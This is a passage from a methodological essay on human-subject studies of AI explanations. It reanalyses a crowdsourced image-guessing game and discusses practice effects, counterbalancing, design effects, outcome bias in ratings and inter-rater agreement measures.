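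Related questions rank first against every baseline, and highlights rank last. The researchers found no significant effect of highlights even with the pooled baseline (p = 0.1), and the gain nearly disappears when workers are compared with their own other sessions. The order of the top two groups is less certain because different people saw related questions alone and related questions with highlights, perhaps 17 workers in each group.

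Ray and colleagues also conclude from the higher scores that workers needed fewer questions when they had explanations. The same workers averaged 5.97 without explanations and 6.52 with them. But a lost game scores zero, so winning more often also raises the average. Nearly all of the improvement came from winning more games, since the average score of a won game (the overall average divided by the win rate) rose by only about an eighth of a point.

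### Practice and carry-over

Every group that saw explanations saw them in the second and fourth sessions, but not in the first and third. A worker who improved steadily would therefore do better in the sessions with explanations even if the explanations were useless.

Ray and colleagues checked whether workers who never saw explanations improved from earlier rounds to later ones. They found no "statistically solid" improvement, which they attributed to the short sessions and the variety of the photographs. They then compared sessions without correcting for learning.

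This was the right group to look at, but it was probably too small. A quarter of 69 workers is about 17, who would have played about 86 games per session. With win rates around 55%, the difference between two such sessions has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 86) = 0.076,

or 7.6 percentage points. Workers would have had to improve by about 15 points for the change to be significant, and the check had an 80% chance of detecting only a true improvement of 21 points or more. Learning worth five points, enough to account for the whole gain from explanations, would most likely have gone unnoticed.

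The alternating sessions allow a better check for the effect of practice. The third session, without explanations, falls midway between the second and fourth, which had them, so steady improvement would raise its win rate by as much as the average of the other two. If the first and third sessions contained equal numbers of games, the table implies a win rate of 64.75% in the third, given the 64.30% average across both. Compared with the third session, the gain from explanations is 4.54 points, so practice at a constant rate explains little of the result. The same calculation gives the highlights group a win rate of 67.7% in its third session, about a point higher than in its sessions with highlights. Each group played few games per session, so the figures for single groups could easily be off by five points or more.

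People can learn substantially while doing similar tasks. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, a 2020 follow-up by Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, 90 people predicted whether an AI would answer questions about photographs correctly. After each prediction, they saw the true answer and the AI's answer. One group of 15 never saw explanations, while the other groups alternated between blocks of five predictions with explanations and blocks of five without. Accuracy did rise over the session, and it rose more steadily in the groups with explanations.

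Participants in that study also got unequal amounts of practice. They made as many predictions as they could in an hour. Those without explanations had less to read and averaged 275 predictions each, while those who saw every kind of explanation averaged 56. The average score of the group without explanations therefore comes largely from experienced participants, which makes explanations look worse than they would after equal practice.

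*Carry-over* is the effect of one condition on performance in a later one. An explanation might teach a worker that the AI miscounts people in crowds, which the worker could use for the rest of the study. In the guessing game, carry-over from the second session would have raised the win rate in the third. The measured gain from explanations, relative to all sessions without them, would then be too small.

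*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026) shows that what people see from an AI can change how they later judge without it. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in photographs were cancerous. They first practised with the right answers, then saw an AI's prediction after making each of their own, and finally worked alone. In the group that saw cautious probabilities from the AI, the share of estimates within ten percentage points of complete certainty fell from almost half at the start to less than 40% in the final phase. Two other groups saw equally accurate predictions from the same AI, with either more confident probabilities or none, and their estimates stayed about as extreme as before. A researcher who used the final phase as a baseline without AI would therefore have been measuring people whom the AI had already influenced.

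The order in which an AI makes its mistakes may also affect how much people trust and rely on it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, describe conflicting earlier results. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw an AI fail early underestimated it, while people who saw it succeed early relied on it too much. Honeycutt and colleagues found no order effects on trust. Pesenti and colleagues then ran two larger experiments with 713 people in total, who checked whether an AI had drawn a box in the right place around a blurred face. In the first, the AI was right on 60% of the 40 images for every group, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group and fell from 80% to 40% for another. The order had a small effect on how closely people agreed with the AI and none on how much they said they trusted it.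 In the second, which split the task into two sessions, order did not affect agreement or trust.

These results suggest that a run of early mistakes would not have badly distorted the guessing game. They don't show whether the order of the conditions mattered, because participants in Pesenti and colleagues' study saw the AI's boxes throughout.

### Counterbalancing

Researchers usually correct for the effects of practice by *counterbalancing*, which means randomly assigning half the workers to start with explanations and half to start without. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial. If everyone improves by the same amount between sessions, the improvement favours explanations in one half of the sample and counts against them in the other, so it cancels out in the average. Buçinca and colleagues used counterbalancing when they randomised the order of their two kinds of explanation.

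Ho and Min (2025) show in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that counterbalancing removes carry-over only if the carry-over is equally strong in both directions. With explanations it is likely to be unequal, because workers who see explanations first can use what they learned in the session without them, while workers who start without explanations have no such knowledge to use later.

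Suppose that workers win 64% of games without explanations and that explanations add five percentage points. Practice adds one point in the second session. Having already seen explanations adds another three points after the explanations are removed.

| Order | First session | Second session | Apparent gain from explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without, then with | 64% | 70% | 6 points |
| With, then without | 69% | 68% | 1 point |

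The average gain is 3.5 points, although the true effect is 5. Ho and Min's analysis explains where the missing points went. In the first session, nobody has seen anything before, so the difference between the two groups is the true effect, 69 − 64 = 5. In the second session, the difference is

true effect + carry-over into the session with explanations − carry-over into the session without them.

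Ho and Min count practice as a form of carry-over, so this comes to 5 + 1 − 4 = 2. The study's estimate is the average of 5 and 2. If the three extra points had applied in both orders, they would have cancelled out, as the practice point does.

Medical trials often deal with carry-over by leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout period, as *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* describes. This works for a drug that leaves the body. A week's break might make workers forget some of what an explanation taught them, but it also gives them time to drop out. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* notes that the order of treatments also matters in medicine, since a placebo can seem effective when patients receive it after a working treatment, while the reverse order carries little risk.

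Researchers can at least analyze each order separately. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who began with explanations written by a language model got 43.1% right early in the task, compared with 20.0% for those who began with another type. An average over both orders would have hidden this gap. If results differ between the orders, researchers can still treat the first session as an ordinary between-group experiment, though they lose the advantage of testing each person twice. Ho and Min do not recommend counterbalanced designs for estimating average effects unless practical constraints, such as a small pool of participants, make them necessary.

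Counterbalancing would also have left half the workers in the guessing game without a baseline from before they saw explanations, because they would have started with them. Starting everyone without explanations provides that baseline, but the effect of the explanations then can't be separated from the effect of practice.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) uses a different fixed order. Participants first made all the decisions alone, then went through the same cases again, in random order, with the AI's help. The researchers chose this over asking for an answer immediately before showing the AI's prediction, since people who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to follow the AI. Because both rounds use the same cases, neither round has harder ones. But participants also get a second chance to think about each case, and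 some would have corrected wrong answers without any help.

### Subtracting the improvement of a control group

A group that never sees explanations can solve the problem of practice without any change of order. Its members play the same sessions at the same points in the study, so their improvement shows how much practice alone is worth. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts that improvement from the improvement of the workers who received explanations:

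effect = (*E*₂ − *E*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁),

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the average scores of the group with explanations before and after they are introduced, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the control group's scores in the same sessions. The two groups need not start at the same level. The method does assume that they would have improved equally if neither had seen explanations, and random assignment makes that plausible.

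In the white blood cell experiment, people who saw the AI's cautious probabilities got 3.8 percentage points more of their classifications right in the final phase than in the first, while people who saw only the AI's verdicts improved by 2.6 points. The difference-in-differences was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, fell by 0.020 from a starting level of 0.063 in the group with cautious probabilities and hardly changed in the group with verdicts. The difference-in-differences was −0.021, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to −0.008. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* therefore provides good evidence that the cautious probabilities improved calibration, but little evidence that they improved accuracy.

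Ray and colleagues had the groups they needed for a difference-in-differences analysis. They used the workers who never saw explanations to test for learning, then added them to the pooled baseline instead of subtracting their improvement from that of the workers who saw explanations. But with only about 17 workers in the control group, the subtraction would have been very imprecise. The group's change from the first session to the second and fourth would have had a standard error of more than six points, which is larger than the effect in question. A study that relies on difference-in-differences needs a control group about as large as the group with explanations.

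### Many games from few workers

The 1,469 games in the study came from 69 people, an average of about 21 games each. Games by the same worker are not independent, because skilled and careful workers tend to win more often than others. Researchers therefore learn less about workers in general from one worker's twentieth game than from a new worker's first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between workers. It ranges from 0, where knowing who played a game doesn't help predict the result, to 1, where each worker always gets the same result.

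To see what this does to an average, take *m* games by one worker, each with variance σ². Independent games would have an average with variance σ²/*m*. Here every pair of games also shares a covariance of ρσ², and each game forms a pair with *m* − 1 others. The variance of the average becomes

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, the number by which researchers must multiply their sample size to make up for the similarity between games.

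With win rates around 65%, an assumed within-worker correlation (ρ) of 0.1, for example, would give workers' underlying win rates a standard deviation of about 15 points, so many workers would fall between 50% and 80%. With 21 games per worker, the design effect would be 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3. If each worker had played under only one condition, the 1,469 games would have been worth about 490 independent ones. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed value of ρ.

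| Assumed ρ | Design effect with 21 games per worker | Independent games that 1,469 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 735 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 490 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 294 |

Within-worker comparisons suffer much less. A skilled worker raises the win rate in the sessions with explanations and in those without, and the subtraction removes most of that skill. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, give a general formula that covers both situations,

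design effect = 1 + (*S* − 1)ρ,

where *S* measures how unevenly the conditions are spread over the workers. They derived it for patients in different hospitals, but it applies equally to games by different workers. If each worker plays all *m* games under one condition, and the groups are balanced, *S* equals *m* and the formula is the same as before. If each worker divides the games equally between conditions, *S* is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.1, that is 0.9, so researchers would need slightly fewer games than if every game came from a different person.

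Suppose three quarters of the guessing games came from workers who played half their games with explanations and half without. If ρ is 0.1, the standard error of the 4.99-point gain is about 2.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 10.3. With the same number of games split between two separate groups of workers, the standard error would have been about 4.9 points. The within-worker design made the estimate much more precise, but the interval still includes zero. Ray and colleagues report p = 0.0015 for the overall improvement, but they list it beside the larger improvement, which is measured against the pooled baseline.

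Even this interval may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if explanations help every worker equally. If they help some workers a lot and others not at all, the average effect depends on which workers took part. Reducing that uncertainty would require more workers, not more games from each of the 69.

The problem is more serious in the follow-up study. Alipour and colleagues compared the groups with explanations to the control group using a chi-squared test, which treats all 10,513 predictions as independent, but the predictions came from 90 people, about 117 each. Even if ρ is as low as 0.05, the design effect for a comparison between groups is about 6.8, so the predictions are equivalent to about 1,550 independent ones. The overall difference had a p-value of 0.0001. In a test of two groups, dividing the chi-squared statistic by 6.8 would raise that p-value to about 0.14.

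A better analysis accounts for which worker gave each answer. Pesenti and colleagues used a mixed model, which estimates a separate starting level for each participant and each image. Including images matters because some are harder for everyone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* instead grouped repeated answers by participant and adjusted the standard errors for that grouping when analyzing how correct and incorrect predictions affected participants. A simpler option is to calculate one difference per worker, the win rate with explanations minus the win rate without, and test whether the average difference is zero. This correctly treats the number of workers as the sample size.

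### Getting more from the baseline

Baseline sessions can also make a comparison between groups more precise. Suppose every worker first plays without explanations, and a randomly chosen half then receive them in a second session. Researchers could ignore the first session and compare the groups' second scores. They could also compare *change scores*, meaning each worker's second score minus the first, or use *baseline adjustment*, in which they predict each worker's second score from the first and compare how far the groups depart from the predictions.

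All three subtract some multiple *b* of the first score from the second. Ignoring the baseline means *b* = 0, and a change score means *b* = 1. If scores in both sessions have variance σ² and correlation *r*, the variance of what remains is

σ² × (1 + *b*² − 2*br*).

With *b* = 1, this variance becomes 2(1 − *r*)σ². It is smallest when *b* = *r*, where it equals (1 − *r*²)σ², and baseline adjustment estimates that value of *b* from the data. The number of workers needed is proportional to the variance, so it scales by the same factors, 2(1 − *r*) and 1 − *r*², as Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019) set out in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*.

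For an effect of *d* = 0.3, the basic formula for two separate groups gives about 175 workers per group. If *r* is 0.6, baseline adjustment multiplies this by 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so 112 workers per group are enough. Change scores multiply it by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so 140 are needed. When *r* is below 0.5, change scores do worse than ignoring the baseline, because they add more noise from the first session than they remove.

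| Correlation *r* | Second session only | Change scores | Baseline adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 175 | 224 | 152 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 175 | 131 |
| 0.6 | 175 | 140 | 112 |

The correlation between measurements of the same person depends on what researchers measure and how much data they collect. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between patients' answers to health questionnaires before and after treatment in 20 trials. The correlations averaged 0.50 and were lower when the measurements were further apart in time. In one trial of shoulder exercises, researchers expected a correlation of 0.5, which reduced the number of patients they needed per group from 45 to 34.

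A session of the guessing game is a much cruder measurement, since five games can produce only six different win rates. If the correlation between single games by the same worker is ρ, the correlation between two sessions of *k* games is

*r* = *k*ρ / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

If ρ is again 0.1, five games give *r* = 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.36, as in the first row of the table. Researchers would need about 14 games in each session to reach 0.6. Five games per worker can give a fair baseline for a whole group, but researchers can learn little from them about any one worker.

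Noisy baselines are also a problem for difference-in-differences when the groups start at different levels. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, attribute this problem to *regression to the mean*. People who score unusually low once tend to score closer to average the next time, because their low score was partly bad luck.

The never-explained workers in the guessing game may have started about 11 points behind the rest. If that gap arose by chance and *r* is 0.36, the expected gap in the next session is only 0.36 × 11, or about 4 points. These workers would then gain about 7 points on the others even if nobody had learned anything. Difference-in-differences would count those 7 points as practice and subtract them from the effect of explanations, which could make a helpful explanation look useless. Baseline adjustment avoids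 this error, as long as the researchers assigned workers to the groups at random, because it subtracts only the 4 points of the original gap that are expected to persist.

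## When workers are asked for their ratings

Workers' ratings depend on when they are asked, because their opinions change as they learn more. A worker may find highlights on a photograph helpful at first, less helpful after the AI gives a silly answer, and even less helpful after losing the game. A worker's accuracy, by contrast, is the same whenever researchers calculate it after a study.

Researchers can ask for a rating at five moments. In this table, the *outcome* is whether the worker's own decision was right.

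| When the worker gives the rating | What it mostly measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | Whether the explanation looks sensible | A hunch about whether the AI will be right |
| After the answer, before the outcome | Whether the explanation seems to help with the decision | Confidence, and the ease of the item |
| After the outcome | Whether the explanation turned out to help | Outcome bias |
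| At the end of a block | Recent experience with several items | Memory, especially of the latest or oddest items |
| At the end of the study | An overall opinion of the AI | First impressions, memory, total score and pay |

### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds no information about the quality of the decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known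 the same facts in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn to judge decisions by their results, which is often sensible, and then keep doing it when it isn't sensible. A bad result also draws attention to the arguments against the decision. These arguments stay prominent even when people try to imagine what they would have thought if they hadn't known the result.

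Workers on Mechanical Turk showed the same bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave 692 of them the heart case, with each worker reading only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most of these workers thought they should take the outcome into account, but even the 44 who thought they shouldn't gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 versus 0.96). That group is small, but its ratings suggest that telling workers to ignore the outcome would not be enough.

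Neither experiment involved AI explanations, but the same bias could easily affect helpfulness ratings. Suppose workers play 100 guessing games with useless explanations and win 60 of them. If researchers ask for ratings afterwards, workers might call the explanations helpful in 70% of the games they won and 40% of the games they lost.

| Rating given after the game | Games won | Games lost | Win rate |
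|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 42 | 16 | 72% |
| Not helpful | 18 | 24 | 43% |

Ray and colleagues had players of their image-guessing game rate the explanations before learning whether they had won. If players had rated them afterwards, winning could have raised the ratings, and it would have looked as if helpful explanations had raised the win rate by 29 points.

Workers can, however, have good reason to change their minds after seeing the outcome. Baron and Hershey told their students the odds, so the result gave them no new information. Workers in an explanation study seldom know how accurate the AI is, so a wrong answer is evidence about its accuracy. If the highlights made a wrong answer look convincing, a worker has good reason to think less of them afterwards. A rating given after the outcome therefore reflects both what the worker has learned about the explanation and how lucky the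 worker was, and researchers cannot separate the two.

### Confidence and easy items

Workers who don't yet know the outcome may still have a good idea of what it will be. Ray and colleagues offered five options, from "Helping a lot" to "Completely Confusing". Suppose a player asks whether there is a dog in the photograph, the AI answers yes, and only one of the five photographs shows a dog. The player feels sure of winning and may well choose "Helping a lot", although the answer alone was enough to identify the photograph. Players in this position usually win, so high ratings would go with high win rates even if nobody looked at the explanations. The pattern in the invented table above could also arise this way, with ratings depending on players' confidence instead of the outcome.

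Ray and colleagues checked whether workers gave high ratings because their sets of photographs were easy. They used a neural network to measure how much the photographs in each set resembled the secret one, since similar photographs make a game harder. Sets were about equally difficult whether workers had rated the explanations "Helping a lot" or "Completely Confusing", so easy sets don't explain the high ratings. But the measure doesn't account for how good the player's question was or how clearly the AI's answer singled out one photograph.

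Results of earlier games can also affect ratings. A worker who has just lost three games in a row may rate the next explanation more harshly, even without knowing how the current game will end. Researchers could withhold all results until the end of the study, but then workers would have little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

### Ratings before the AI's answer

Asking even earlier, before workers see the AI's answer, prevents them from rating the answer instead of the explanation. Alipour and colleagues did this in the study described earlier, in which 90 people predicted whether an AI would answer questions about photographs correctly. Besides the control group, there were five groups of 15:

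- One group saw maps of the areas of the photograph that weighed most in the AI's answer.
- One saw the same kind of map and could redraw it to see how the AI's answer changed.
- One saw maps that picked out whole objects.
- One saw labelled boxes around objects, a diagram of how the objects were related, and a written explanation.
- One saw every kind of explanation.

In a trial with explanations, participants saw the photograph, the question and the explanations, and rated how much each explanation helped them predict whether the AI would be right. They then made their prediction and said how confident they were. After seeing the true answer and the AI's five most likely answers, they rated how much they had relied on the explanations.

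When participants rated explanations as more helpful, their predictions were better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. Alipour and colleagues take the link between ratings and performance as strong evidence that the explanations were effective. But the same pattern would appear if participants simply gave high ratings when they expected the AI to succeed.

Suppose participants predict success 80% of the time when they like an explanation and 60% of the time when they don't, and cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones at all. If the AI is right on 70% of questions, their predictions are as follows.

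| Correct predictions | Explanation rated helpful | Explanation rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI is right | 80% | 60% |
| When the AI is wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Overall | 62% | 54% |

The overall figure for the first column is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%. Participants predict better overall when they rate an explanation helpful only because the AI is usually right, so expecting it to be right is usually correct. If the AI were right less than half the time, the same participants would predict worse when they rated an explanation helpful.

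The explanations may still have helped. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw explanations predicted its failure more often than the control group did. That comparison is better evidence than the ratings, despite the statistical problem described earlier.

When the AI was wrong, people predicted best if they said they had relied on the explanations either very heavily or not at all. In interviews, some who had ignored the explanations said they went by their general sense of the AI and by similar questions they had seen before. But the reliance ratings are self-reports, so they don't measure reliance as defined earlier. Participants also gave them at the end of the trial, when they knew whether they had predicted correctly, and someone who had just succeeded may have given the explanation too much credit. Asking straight after the prediction would have avoided this second problem.

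Alipour and colleagues do not say where they found their participants, but the one-hour sessions and follow-up interviews suggest that they ran the study in person rather than on Mechanical Turk. Their participants may have looked at the explanations more patiently than crowd workers would have.

Several of the same researchers ran a smaller study, which they describe as in-person. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), 20 people rated attention maps from one of two AIs before seeing its answers. With the older AI, they called 17% of the maps for counting questions unhelpful, compared with 8% for questions about what someone in the photograph was doing. That AI answered 46% of the counting questions correctly, compared with 81% of the questions about actions. The ratings alone can't show whether the maps were less informative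 for counting or participants found counting questions harder and marked the maps down for it.

### Rating the same thing twice

In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested their book recommender's explanations by asking participants to rate the same book twice. Participants first rated a recommended book using only the explanation, with the title and author hidden. They then rated it again after looking at its Amazon page, which stood in for reading the book.

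If the two ratings match, the explanation helped the person predict accurately how much they would like the book. If the first is higher, the explanation made them expect to like it more than they did. A chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the book made participants expect too much. They judged books more accurately from a list of keywords, or from a list of the books they had rated earlier that had most influenced the recommendation.

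Learning more before the second rating is an advantage here, because participants are rating the book, not the explanation. The method suits matters of taste, where the person's later opinion is the best available standard. It doesn't suit detecting fake hotel reviews, where the standard is whether the review is fake, regardless of the worker's opinion.

### Blocks, whole studies and first impressions

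Ratings at the end of a block can show what workers have learned about an AI in general. Alipour and colleagues divided their in-person study into blocks of four questions: one about counting, one about an action, one about an object and one about an attribute such as colour. After each block, participants ranked the four by how well the AI seemed to have understood them. In the final blocks, rankings of the newer AI correlated with its true strengths at 0.92 when people had seen attention maps and 0.61 when they hadn't. For the older AI, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.76. Each group had only ten people. Four questions are few enough to remember, so these rankings probably depend less on memory than a questionnaire after 100 questions would.

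If researchers wait longer to ask for a rating, it may depend more on when the AI made its mistakes. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar creatures, each with an AI's label and a highlighted explanation. The AI labelled 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and half saw all the wrong ones first. Some had studied entomology for at least a year, while others knew little about it. None were Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers asked about trust after every five photographs and in a longer questionnaire at the end.

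Among people who knew about insects, those who saw the correct labels first reported much higher trust, averaged over the eight ratings. The order made no significant difference to the trust of novices, who often couldn't spot the errors. Nourani and colleagues interpret this as a first-impression effect in knowledgeable users. However, the average is a poor test of that interpretation, because the two groups had seen different evidence at every rating but the last.

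| Photographs seen so far | 5, 10 or 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy so far, correct labels first | 100% | 95% | 76% | 63% | 54% | 47.5% |
| AI's accuracy so far, wrong labels first | 0% | 0% | 16% | 30% | 40% | 47.5% |

Averaged over the eight ratings, the AI's accuracy so far was about 80% when the correct labels came first and 17% when the incorrect ones did. A worker whose trust was exactly proportional to this accuracy would therefore report far more trust, on average, in the correct-first order, even without any lasting first impression.

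Ratings at the end are a fairer test because everyone had seen the same 40 labels by then, but the results were mixed. Among knowledgeable people, those who had seen the correct labels first gave significantly higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. In the trust questionnaire, the effect of order just missed significance (p = 0.055) and was not significantly stronger among knowledgeable people. Participants' comments suggest that early errors can have a lasting effect on trust. One person noticed that the AI had become much better towards the end, but had already stopped trusting it because its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous".

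Most crowd workers are novices in specialist subjects, but they can easily spot errors in other tasks, such as judging whether a beer review is favourable. First impressions could matter in those tasks, although Pesenti and colleagues found no effect of order on reported trust when people checked for boxes around faces.

Trust can also change over several days. For *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) recruited 201 people on Prolific, a crowdsourcing site similar to Mechanical Turk. In three sessions within a week, participants searched for houses that met a list of requirements and could ask an AI for a suggestion. The AI gave good advice in some sessions and bad advice in others, depending on the participant's group. Participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire after each session.

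First impressions strongly influenced trust, but people who got bad advice in the first session could regain their trust if later advice was consistently good. A single questionnaire at the end of the week would have missed both the loss and the recovery. Each session had only two searches, so people gave their first trust score after very little experience with the AI. Most Mechanical Turk studies lasted a single session, so their trust ratings may also reflect first impressions that would have changed with further use.

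### Asking can make workers look

Frequent ratings depend less on workers' memory, but they may also change how workers behave. Someone who has to rate an explanation will probably look at it first. Nourani and colleagues asked participants to rate, for every photograph, whether the highlights were appropriate and how confident they were in the AI's label, partly to focus their attention on both. The researchers also warn that asking people directly about trust may reveal the study's purpose and affect their answers.

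People who don't have to rate each explanation may hardly read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people on Prolific predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered each case once alone and again after seeing an AI's suggestion, which most groups saw with an explanation. They filled in a questionnaire only after all 15 cases. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

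Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This probably exaggerates how little people read, since the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Participants generally spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them. The quick answers were not careless, since 75% of final answers given in under two seconds were right, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20, perhaps because participants spent longer on harder cases. They seem to have read explanations when they expected to learn something from them.

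The contrast matters for studies that collect a rating on every trial. An explanation may improve decisions when workers have to consider it, but not help people who would normally skip it. It could also mislead attentive workers more than hurried ones. Spillner and colleagues ask how researchers can test people's understanding of explanations without the test making them read more closely, but they do not answer the question.

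Rating questions can also make a comparison unfair. In Ray and colleagues' game, workers stopped after each question to rate the explanations, but only in the sessions that had them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from pausing to think. Researchers could rule this out by asking workers without explanations to rate how helpful the AI's answer was.

A more direct test would randomly assign half the workers to rate explanations as they go and the other half to rate them only at the end. If the first half spend longer on the explanations or make different decisions, asking for ratings during the task has changed what the study measures.

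### A schedule for one trial

A study of fake hotel reviews could apply these lessons as follows. Each worker judges 40 reviews, and for each one the screens appear in this order:

1. The worker reads the review, chooses "genuine" or "fake", and gives a confidence from 50% to 100%.
2. The AI's verdict and explanation appear. The software records how long the worker spends on this screen.
3. The worker gives a final answer and a new confidence.
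4. For eight of the 40 reviews, chosen at random, the worker answers the question "How much did the explanation help you decide about this review?" on a 5-point scale. There is also an option for "I didn't look at it".
5. The correct answer appears, and the worker moves on to the next review.

After every ten reviews, the worker also rates their trust in the AI. The AI makes the same number of mistakes in each set of ten, so a change in trust isn't just due to a run of errors. A randomly chosen half of the workers don't do step 4 or answer the trust questions until the end.

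Workers rate helpfulness after giving their final answer, so that the question can't influence that answer, and before seeing the correct answer, so that the outcome can't influence the rating. One drawback of step 1 is that people may stick to an answer they have already given. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who took longer over their first answer were less likely to change it.

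Suppose a worker calls a review fake with 60% confidence. The AI says it is genuine and highlights the name of a nearby street. The worker switches to "genuine" with 75% confidence and rates the explanation's helpfulness 4 out of 5. The next screen reveals that the review is fake. Because the worker gave the rating before seeing the answer, it reflects how helpful the explanation seemed during the decision. If asked after seeing the answer, the worker might have given the same explanation a 2. The researcher can also see from the switch that the high rating accompanied a wrong decision. To avoid mistaking differences in initial confidence for differences in helpfulness, the researcher can compare this rating with those of other workers who also began at "fake" with about 60% confidence and saw the same verdict.

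## How consistent helpfulness and trust ratings are

Suppose three workers read the same explanation and rate its helpfulness 2, 4 and 5 out of 5. The average is 3.7, but three other workers might have produced an average of 2.7 or 4.3. Before researchers compare such averages, they need to know how much the scores depend on who gave them. Consistency can mean several things here:

- *Agreement* is how far different workers give the same explanation the same score.
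- *Stability* is how far a study produces the same results when researchers repeat it.
- *Internal consistency* is how well one worker's answers to several questions about the same thing, such as trust in the AI, fit together.

A study's ratings can be consistent in one sense but not in another. If one worker answers 6 to every question on a 7-point trust scale and another answers 2 to every question, each worker's answers are consistent, but the two workers disagree. Workers who disagree about most explanations can still produce stable averages if there are enough of them.

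### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of explanations that every worker scored the same. It can mislead, because workers who give almost everything a 4 will often match by chance. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this by comparing two quantities:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

On a 5-point scale, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores. Observed disagreement is the average over pairs of scores for the same explanation, and expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of scores in the study. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. The measure works even when each worker rates only some of the items, as crowd workers usually do.

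In this invented example, workers A and B rate four explanations of mixed quality and four good ones.

| | Mixed explanations (A, B) | Good explanations (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |
| Second | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Third | 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Fourth | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected disagreement | 4.82 | 0.536 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | −0.40 |

In both columns, the workers match once and differ by one point three times. The mixed explanations received scores from 1 to 5, so a one-point difference is relatively small. The good explanations all received a 4 or a 5, so one point is the largest difference between any two scores. Alpha therefore measures how well the scores distinguish these particular explanations, as well as how closely the workers agree.

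Real ratings can also have a low alpha even when the raters' scores are close. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people rated AI-written justifications of fact-checking verdicts from 0 to 10. For coherence, alpha was −0.043, although the two scores were within one point of each other in 92% of cases. Researchers who report a low alpha should therefore also report the typical difference between scores.

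By convention, an alpha above 0.80 is strong and one between 0.67 and 0.80 is acceptable, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a paper on emergency braking in vehicles. Alpha for ratings of explanations is often below 0.67. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (2022), Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test rated explanations of the answers to language puzzles. Alpha for grammar was 0.63 for explanations of easy puzzles and 0.61 for hard ones. Alpha for how well the explanations supported the answer was 0.51 for easy puzzles and 0.43 for hard ones. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), three people judged whether each written explanation was acceptable, answering only yes or no, yet alpha was 0.34 for one set of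 questions and 0.39 for another.

Experts can disagree just as much. In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists rated AI-written teaching materials. Their agreement (alpha) reached 0.66 for one model's textbook summaries but was 0.05 for multiple-choice questions.

### The same stories on three days

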